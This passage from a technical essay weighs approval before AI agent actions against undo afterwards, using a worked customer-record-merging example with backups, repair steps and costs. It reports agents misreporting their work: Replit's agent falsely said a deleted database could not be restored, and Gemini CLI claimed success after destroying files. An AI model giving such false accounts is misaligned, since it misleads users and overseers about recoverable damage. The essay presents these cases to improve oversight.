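Reading the first 100 merges has only a 26% chance of revealing the problem, because they are no more likely than any others to be wrong. Reading merges from the list works much better. Suppose the list contains 600 merges, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones. One in 15 is then wrong, instead of one in 200, and reading 100 of them gives a 98% chance of catching at least one wrong merge. For the same chance with merges chosen at random, the reviewer would have to read about 1,350, which would take more than 22 hours.

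The planted merges show how far to trust the reviewer. A reviewer who finds about 12 of the 20 is performing as assumed. If the reviewer finds only one or two, the true recognition rate may be nearer 6%. The chance of catching a real error would then be about 33%, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that there are no real errors.

As soon as someone finds one wrong merge, the company should hold the statements and check the other 500 merges on the list. Ten wrong merges aren't on the list, perhaps because one of the two customers in each hadn't ordered recently. The payment records may reveal these ten, and an AI checker with access to those records could examine all 10,000 merges.

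If the agent goes on to merge 400 new duplicates every night, the company can use CUSUM to monitor how many end up on the list. At the same rate, about 24 would be on the list on a normal night, with a standard deviation of almost 5, so a rise to 29 is a shift of about one standard deviation. The company would take an average of 15 nights to detect that shift if it accepts one false alarm every 10,000 nights (γ = 10,000), or six nights if it accepts one every 100.

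## Keeping older states and repairing damage found late

A company that can't find an agent's mistakes sooner can keep old states longer. Reaching back a year takes 366 daily copies of a database, but only 28 if the copies are spaced further apart as they get older. Repairing damage that old is harder than storing the copies, because people have usually added weeks of good work since. The undo systems that researchers built for agents in 2025 and 2026 offer little help with such repairs, because they reverse mistakes during a run or just after it.

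### Copies that reach back a year

Because the guaranteed clean period is the retention period minus the time between copies, twelve monthly copies, made 30 days apart, guarantee only 330 days, and a full year takes 14. But with monthly copies alone, a full restore could erase up to 30 days of good work even if someone noticed the mistake the next morning. A better schedule keeps recent copies close together and older ones further apart:

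| Copies | Number kept | Guaranteed clean period | Greatest gap between the copy and the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 8 | 7 days | 1 day |
| Weekly | 6 | 35 days | 7 days |
| Monthly | 14 | 390 days | 30 days |

Under the invented lognormal distribution of detection latencies used earlier, which has a median of 14 days, extending the window from 35 days to a year lowers m, the share of mistakes found after the window closes, from 27% to about 1.5%.

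The price depends on whether each copy is complete. Suppose the database takes up 200 GB, 1% of it changes each day, and storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month:

| Scheme | Storage | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 366 complete daily copies | 73,200 GB | $1,464 |
| 28 complete copies, spaced as above | 5,600 GB | $112 |
| One complete copy and 365 daily sets of changes | 930 GB | $19 |

Saving one complete copy and then only each day's changes takes the least storage, but it is also the most fragile scheme. A complete copy can be restored on its own, while restoring yesterday's state under this scheme requires the original copy and every set of changes since. After a year, that is 366 pieces. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of being unreadable, there is a 31% chance that at least one is unreadable.

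The most useful copy is one made just before the agent starts, because it contains everything up to that moment and none of the agent's mistakes. Keeping it would cost this company $4 a month. Old copies may need old software to open them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that update themselves, recommends storing the earlier settings, tool versions and migration steps needed for a rollback, and testing the rollback in advance.

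### Records that only grow

A company can avoid some restores by keeping an append-only record, in which each correction is a new entry and the old entry stays in place. Vanlightly recommends this design because bad data can't overwrite good data, and a later entry can retract an error.

For the customer records, the agent would add an entry stating that customers A and B are the same person, and leave both original records unchanged. Undoing 50 wrong merges on day 40 would then take 50 more entries, with no need for a backup. Every order should keep its original customer number too, or nobody will know which of the two people placed an order after the merge. The design works only if the agent can't edit or delete past entries.

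### Holding messages and payments

A queue can delay the moment when an action becomes impossible to undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent's outgoing messages and requests in an "outbox" and releases them only after checking the whole task, including where the information in each message came from. Each entry has a unique key so that the system doesn't send it twice after a crash.

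If the customer company held its first statements for three days, W would rise from 9 days to 12. If detection latency is exponentially distributed with a median of 14 days, this delay alone would lower m only from 64% to 55%. The delay would help much more if someone used it for a planned check, such as reading the 100 suspicious merges described in the monitoring plan.

Some delays do no harm. If an agent approves an invoice due in 30 days, the company can hold the payment for four weeks and still pay on time. Urgent messages, such as fraud warnings, may not be able to wait. In either case, the agent shouldn't have permission to empty the queue of held actions.

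### The legal limit on keeping personal data

Data-protection law can prevent a company from keeping backups for a long time, even if it can afford the storage. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed time limit, so a company that keeps customer backups for a year has to justify keeping them that long.

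People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond. Deleting one person's data from 28 backups is laborious, and if the backups are immutable, it is impossible until they expire. Britain's data-protection regulator accepts that erased data may remain in a backup until the organisation overwrites the backup, provided nobody uses the data in the meantime and the organisation explains this to the person.

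Restoring a backup can bring back customer records that the company had erased. To prevent this, the company can keep a minimal list of erasures outside the backups and apply it to every restored copy. It can also keep less data. To reverse 10,000 merges, it needs the 20,000 original records and a list of which ones the agent joined, so it could keep those for a year and let the full backups expire after 35 days.

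### Undo systems built for agents

Four recent research systems automate undo while an agent is working.

STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services. It records the system's state before each batch of up to 20 commands, then uses alerts, broken service guarantees and failed machines to judge whether the batch made the fault worse. If it did, STRATUS reverses the commands, starting with the last. It refuses commands that it can't undo or replaces them with ones it can, for example by moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) report in *STRATUS* that the system fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as earlier agents in two sets of tests.

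AgentRewind saves an agent's working history and files at each decision, so an agent that gets stuck can return to an earlier point with a note about what went wrong. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRewind* that this raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. When they restored the history but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, which was worse than having no rewind at all. Restoring only the history leaves the agent with a false picture of its files, because it has forgotten changes that are still in place.

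Planarian also saves running programs, and it can reverse changes to a remote database. Before each change, it stores the old rows so it can write them back later. In tests by Guo, Chen and colleagues (*Planarian*, 2026), this added 1% to 3% to the time an agent needed for administration and database tasks. The prototype handles remote changes only in databases and rejects requests it can't reverse.

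Cordon keeps file changes in a separate copy until the whole task passes its checks. Its developers wrote 45 tasks in which an unprotected agent always broke a rule, and Cordon stopped all 45 before any harmful change took effect. In 15 rollback trials, it left no stray changes and the work could always continue, while Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences and never allowed the work to continue.

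| System | What it saves | Effects that have already left the system | When the tests used undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | State of the cloud resources it changes | Blocks commands it can't undo | After each batch of commands |
| AgentRewind | Agent's history and files | Can't undo them | During a run, or from the point where it failed |
| Planarian | Files, running programs and old database rows | Reverses database changes | During or at the end of a run |
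| Cordon | File changes and unsent messages | Records them so that people can compensate | Right after a failed step |

None of these tests involved damage that someone found days later, and some of the designs depend on that not happening. Planarian's guarantee holds only if nobody else changes the same data. Suppose an agent changes a customer's address on day 0 and the customer enters a new one on day 20. Restoring the old row on day 40 would erase the customer's correction. Nothing would prompt STRATUS to reverse the wrong merges, because they trigger no alerts and break no machines.

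Restoring the agent's own state often isn't enough, even during a run. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated it. They also warn that a restored agent may repeat a payment. Software that blocks duplicates may miss the second payment because the agent can word the new request differently.

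*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of recovery features in real use, across 38 coding tools and other agent systems. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure. Rollback fully succeeded in one report out of 15. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another case, Kilo Code's undo feature reversed the main agent's edits but not those of its helper agents. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which people file when something breaks, so these figures can't be read as failure rates. Logs had the best record, with seven full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures, because they let people work out what had happened and repair it themselves.

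### Checking what an agent says about recovery

A reversible mistake can become permanent if an agent wrongly tells the user that it can't be undone and the user believes it. In 2025, Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore his deleted database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin recovered the data anyway and concluded, according to Fortune, that the agent had either made up its answer or lacked information about the available options. He said afterwards that he should have challenged it.

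Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not act. Separating the databases makes this kind of accident less likely, but none of these changes makes an agent's statements about recovery reliable.

Agents can also mistake permanent damage for a reversible change. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and each later move command destroyed a file. The agent reported success, and when the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

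After a loss, someone should stop the agent from writing anything more, check the provider's backup screen and documentation, and ask its support staff. An agent's claim that it has restored everything also needs checking. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a screen can look exactly as it did before while a hidden settings file is different. The paper tests a recovery by repeating the steps that originally came next and checking that the task ends the same way.

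It is also safer to restore a saved version than to ask a model to reconstruct one. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid an agent's previous instructions and had a model write an undo for a change to them. Restoring the saved instructions brought back the agent's original behaviour, but the model's undo didn't. The researchers tried only three such undos, all similar.

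### Repairing the customer records

Suppose the customer company has adopted the schedule of 28 copies when the complaint arrives on day 40. It can repair the damage in six steps:

1. **Stop the agent**, along with any other agent or scheduled job that changes the same records. Mark the suspicious records and block their statements, but don't delete them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) advises isolating bad data and recording where it came from before removing anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence needed to trace the damage.
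2. **Put a hold on expiring copies.** This should happen at the first suspicion, before anyone knows the cause. Once the hold is in place, the search for a clean copy can take as long as necessary. If the provider doesn't allow a hold, an engineer can export the oldest copies instead.
3. **Date the damage.** The agent's log gives the date if it still exists. Otherwise, engineers can take one record they know to be wrong and look for it in the middle copy. If it is wrong there too, they try an older copy, and if not, a newer one. Halving the range each time takes at most five restores for 28 copies. This works only if the record stayed wrong once it had gone wrong.
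4. **Find the last clean copy.** Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, give a rule for agents that also works here, which is to choose the latest saved state that doesn't contain the cause of the failure. An older one loses more good work, and a newer one keeps the fault. Checking one record isn't enough, because others may have gone wrong earlier.
5. **Restore it beside the live system**, as a separate database, so that customers can keep ordering and a bad restore does no further harm.
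6. **Carry the correct values across** to the live system, without overwriting anything that people have changed since.

For the last step, engineers compare three versions of each field: the one in the clean copy, the one the agent wrote and the one in the live system now. Here is one customer whose record the agent merged with a stranger's:

| Field | Clean copy | After the merge | Day 40 | What to do |
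|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | 4 Mill Lane | 9 High Street | 9 High Street | Restore 4 Mill Lane |
| Email | Old address | Old address | New address | Keep the new address |
| Phone | Ends in 11 | Ends in 22 | Ends in 33 | Ask the customer |

If nobody has changed a field since the agent did, software can restore the original value. If the agent never changed the field, the current value stays. A person has to decide only when both the agent and someone else have changed it, because the new phone number could belong to either customer. The company also has to use payment cards and delivery addresses to divide the orders placed since day 0 between the two customers.

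The clean copy may be up to 30 days older than the merges, so it can lack changes that customers made just before day 0. A copy made just before the agent started would avoid this problem. The company should also correct the matching rule before restarting the agent, or the agent will merge the same people's records again.

### When a full rollback costs too much

Restoring the whole database would be simpler, but if the company takes 300 orders a day, going back 40 days would erase 12,000 orders to fix 50 records. Going forward without restoring anything can also fail. In one of Zhuang and colleagues' tests, an agent repaired some software and then accidentally overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. When it carried on, it created replacements that didn't match the originals. When it started over, it got the files back but lost its repairs. It kept both only when it returned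 to the moment just before the accident.

Restoring the state from 40 days earlier would erase a great deal of other people's work done since then, so the company would need some way to put that work back. Brown and Patterson's 2003 email system replayed users' actions after a repair. It recorded what users asked for, such as delivering or moving a message, rather than the resulting changes on disk. The prototype slowed the email service only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of these records.

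Replaying can produce results that differ from what people saw the first time. For example, if the repair adds a virus filter, a message that someone has already read may change or disappear. The system detected such differences and could explain them to the user, but people could still remember the original message. For each application, developers also have to define which requests to record and how to handle conflicts.

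*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system designed to repair computers after a break-in without replaying everything. Retro records which programs read and wrote which data, so it can trace everything that depended on an unwanted action. It then reverses that action and reruns only the legitimate steps that the action affected. If an intruder changed one file and only two programs read it, Retro can leave the rest of the computer's work alone.

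In tests on ten attacks, Retro could often repair the computer without asking the user for help. But it slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced 4 to 150 GB of logs a day. A year of logs would take up 1,460 to 54,750 GB, which would cost about $29 to $1,095 a month at the storage price used above. Keeping logs for less time costs less, but selective repair then doesn't work for damage older than the oldest log. Retro also records only what happens on the computer. Its records can show that a program produced a report from damaged data, but not that a manager read the report and cancelled an order.

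### Telling people who relied on the error

The company also needs to tell everyone who received the wrong data, starting with those who can still change their plans. For example, it needs to tell a supplier who hasn't shipped an order before an analyst who used the same figures in last month's report.

Software can find some of these recipients. *SAFEFLOW* (2025) describes a system that records how an agent's steps depend on one another and notifies the later steps when an earlier one fails. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* extends the search to summaries, search indexes, stored plans and the memories of other agents, any of which may still contain the error after someone has corrected the original. It notes that a repair is complete only for the copies people have found.

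Each notice should state which data was wrong and between which dates, give the correct values, and explain what the recipient needs to do. "We have updated your records" is not enough, because it gives the reader no reason to reconsider a decision.

The law may also set a deadline for reporting the wrong statements. Sending one customer's purchase records to another is a personal data breach under the GDPR. The company must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell the customers concerned if the risk to them is high. If the company discovers on day 40 that it sent the wrong statements on day 9, it still has three days to report them to the regulator.

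## Choosing between approval beforehand and undo afterwards

Approval beforehand is worth the effort when many mistakes would go unnoticed until it was too late to undo them, and the approver would catch a fair share of them. Undo takes less effort when people notice nearly every mistake in time. Some damage is too subtle for an approver to catch and appears too late to undo. In those cases, it can help to let the agent work on a copy and to confirm the result once people can see it.

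### The case for undo

People often find it easier to judge a result than a proposal. *GoEX* (2024) makes this argument by comparing an agent's work to a cake, which is better tested by tasting it than by checking the recipe. Someone who approves a command has to work out what it will do, and the command may not reveal that. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes a routine request to build a program. The approval prompt shows only the build command, but a malicious component in the project then reads the user's private login key and changes settings elsewhere on the computer.

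Relying on undo also spares people a stream of permission requests that they soon stop reading. Claude Code's users accept nearly all of its requests. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point used a mode that skips requests or told the agent to stop asking about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips requests.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did this. The sample wasn't representative, and the developers reported their own habits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that a high approval rate may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so it doesn't show that people trust the agent.

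*GoEX* didn't test its argument on users, and people may also tire of checking results. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by agents. They approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents' code may have improved, which the study didn't measure. Still, a company that replaces approval with checks afterwards can't assume the checkers will stay attentive.

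### The case for approval

Approval beforehand needs no backup, and it stops a mistake before anyone can act on it. For the mistakes an approver catches, it doesn't matter how long the undo window is or how long people would have taken to notice the mistake.

Noticing a mistake quickly is sometimes not enough to undo it. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that said when the user noticed the harm, 83% said immediately, 10% said later and 8% said never. Yet the harm was permanent in 40% of the reports that said whether recovery was possible. The true share is probably lower, because people are more likely to report serious losses, but the users who suffered permanent harm needed something to stop the agent beforehand.

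*GoEX* notes that checking results isn't always better than checking the process, which may be preferable for an audit report. It also notes that feedback may arrive after other work has built on a mistake. For actions that nobody can undo, it proposes limiting what the agent can do, for example by letting it read emails but not send them.

People don't approve everything automatically. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. For the customer records, a plan would state the rule for matching duplicates, and an approver could ask what happens when two people share a name. That question might prevent all 50 wrong merges, which the approver probably wouldn't manage by reading 10,000 separate requests.

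Claude Code combines the two approaches. In its automatic mode, it edits files inside a project without a safety check because Anthropic reasons that users can review those edits through version control. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that a person review the agent's actions.

### The cost of one change

Suppose an agent is about to change a setting on a company's servers, and the change has a 1% chance of being wrong. A mistake costs $50 if repaired within the undo window and $20,000 if found later. Approval costs $5 of someone's time and catches half of all mistakes. These figures are invented.

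If 18% of mistakes outlast the window, as in the earlier example with a 35-day window and exponential latency, then

cost without approval = 1% × (82% × $50 + 18% × $20,000) = $36.41

cost with approval = $5 + 50% × $36.41 = $23.21

The table shows how the result changes with m, the share of mistakes that outlast the window, and with the approver's success:

| m | Undo alone | Approver catches 50% | Approver catches 10% |
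|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $4.49 | $7.25 | $9.04 |
| 5% | $10.48 | $10.24 | $14.43 |
| 18% | $36.41 | $23.21 | $37.77 |

With an approver who catches half the mistakes, approval pays once m is above roughly 5%. More generally, it pays if

share of mistakes caught × cost without approval > cost of approval

When m is 18%, the approver has to catch at least 13.7% of mistakes for approval to break even. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6%, so they would about break even. At their early rate of 17%, approval would save $1.19 per change, but at their later rate of 5%, it would lose $3.18. So a company can make approval worthless by asking for it too often.

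If nobody can undo the action, m is 100% and each change costs $200 on average without approval. Even an approver who catches only 5% of mistakes reduces that to $195, including the $5 for the approval.

A software check can be cheaper and more consistent than a person. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. On a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, it missed 17%. But the check looks for dangerous actions that the user didn't authorise. It would probably have allowed the wrong merges, because the company had asked the agent to merge customers.

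### Mistakes that get past both safeguards

Some damage starts long after the action that causes it. Suppose the agent's change turns off a monthly job that archives sales records, and the sales system deletes its own copies after 60 days. The change looks like harmless tidying, and every page and report continues to work. If the agent makes it in early January, the accountants may not look for the archive until the end of December, when about ten months of records are gone. An engineer can turn the job back on in a minute, but that won't recover the lost records.

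An approver might catch only 10% of mistakes like this. At an m of 18%, approval would then raise the cost per change from $36 to about $38, because the approver's time would cost more than the mistakes it prevented. The true m for such mistakes is probably higher, which would make approval worthwhile again, but most of the losses would remain.

An approver's average success rate can also be misleading, because the mistakes that get past an approver may be the slowest to surface. A wrong value that looks normal in a request will usually look normal in the database too. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. Here is an invented example in which half the mistakes are obvious and half are subtle:

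| | Obvious | Subtle | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in 10,000 changes | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Share the approver catches | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Share that outlast the window | 2% | 34% | 18% |
| Found too late without approval | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Found too late with approval | 0.1 | 15.3 | 15.4 |

The approver still catches half the mistakes, and m is still 18% overall. But approval now saves only 44 cents per change, instead of $13.20, because people would have noticed most of those mistakes in time anyway. Of the mistakes that get through, 31% go unnoticed until it is too late to undo them. Approval could also delay detection if colleagues assume that someone has already checked the change.

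An operator can test whether the errors that approvers miss also take longest to detect by planting harmless errors in approval requests and letting the missed ones go ahead. If they do, the operator should calculate the value of approval separately for each kind of mistake.

### Confirming once the results are visible

A company can also let the agent finish its work away from live data, then review the result before applying it. *GoEX* suggests that online services offer a "dry run", which would show users the outcome of an action before they approve it. This lets people judge the result, as they would when relying on undo, but before live data changes.

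Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. It also takes snapshots so that the agent can correct itself. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less. Staging can't take back a secret that a program has already read and sent elsewhere, so YoloFS also requires permission before a program opens sensitive files.

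A similar arrangement can protect business records. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes a cleaning company whose agent updates job records from forms that employees upload. The agent could overwrite a good record, which could affect what people are paid. A second agent now collects new records in a temporary store and notifies an employee, who can undo a mistake.

The agent could make all 10,000 customer record merges in a copy of the database. The company could then compare them with the payment provider's list and have someone read the suspicious ones, as in the monitoring plan. The undo window would begin only when the company moved the merges to the live system. The live records would keep changing during the checks, so the company should check the merges promptly or move them across in batches.

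For the server setting, the company could try the change on a few servers first. With the exponential latency behind the 18% figure, half of all mistakes show up within 14 days. A two-week trial would catch as many as the approver does, at an expected cost of about $18 per change, plus the cost of running the trial and waiting. This assumes that mistakes show up as quickly on a few servers as on all of them, which is optimistic for rare faults.

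A two-week trial wouldn't reveal the missing sales archive, because nothing goes wrong in the first two weeks. Someone would have to move the copy's clock forward and run the year-end report on it.

### Reversibility with an expiry date

Several researchers sort actions by how far people can reverse them. *Revisable by Design* uses four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file |
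| Reversible | Another action undoes it exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it |
| Compensable | Another action makes up for it, at a cost | Cancelling a ticket for a fee |
| Irreversible | Nothing makes up for it at a reasonable cost | Deleting the only copy of some data |

An action's class never changes. In the paper's simulations, late corrections require more work only because the agent has taken more actions by then, and no means of undoing an action expires.

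An action's class can change even if the agent does nothing more. The wrong merges are reversible until the first statements go out, compensable until the last clean backup expires, and irreversible after that unless someone can rebuild the records by hand. An operator who uses these classes should therefore write a date next to each one.

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further by working out a recovery path before the agent acts. A person first records how each of the agent's tools can be reversed, using five tiers that run from an exact inverse to an effect that has left the system. When the agent proposes an action, the software searches these records for steps that would undo it. It scores the path from 0 to 1 according to its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. The software predicts that the path would work but doesn't test it.

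Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a phone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Airline scores rose for four of the models, but most retail scores fell, perhaps because POLAR blocked returns and exchanges that customers wanted. With one model on the airline tasks, a version that blocked nearly every change did about as well as the full system, so the recovery paths may have contributed little. The scores don't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

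POLAR doesn't account for detection latency. One of its tiers covers actions that are reversible while some condition holds. That condition could be a deadline, although none of the examples uses one. But POLAR would check the deadline before the action, before any of the time has passed, rather than when someone notices the mistake.

Showing an approver the recovery path could still help if it included dates. For the merges, the request could show that the company has 35 days to restore the records from last night's backup, that statements go out on day 9, and that people took 40 days to notice the last such mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests stronger warnings for requests whose effects are hard to recover from.

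### A decision table for four ordinary tasks

Whether to require approval beforehand or rely on undo afterwards depends on how long it takes to detect the mistakes that are slower to surface, when undo stops being possible, and who acts on the result in the meantime. The latencies below are illustrative, and an operator should replace them with figures from past mistakes or from mistakes planted as tests.

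| Task | Slower mistakes surface after | Window | Spread | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying an internal handbook | 10 days | 30 days of old versions | A few colleagues read it | Undo |
| Booking a sales meeting | 1 day | Seconds after the invitation goes out | One customer receives it | Quick approval |
| Merging customer records | 40 days | 9 days | Customers receive statements | Work on a copy, then confirm |
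| Paying an invoice by bank transfer | 30 days | None once the bank has the order | Money leaves the company | Approval, with a spending limit |

Approval beforehand suits the meeting because the approver can spot a wrong name or time in the request within seconds. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, added this kind of confirmation to a scheduling agent. For the bank transfer, the approver should compare the amount and account number with the original order, because an invoice for the wrong amount can look normal.

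These choices can change with how the agent works. If it saves the handbook every few minutes, a limit on the number of versions could remove the last correct version overnight, so undo is no longer enough unless someone saves a separate copy first. Delaying the customer statements until day 60 would not make undo enough for the merges, because the backups expire on day 35.
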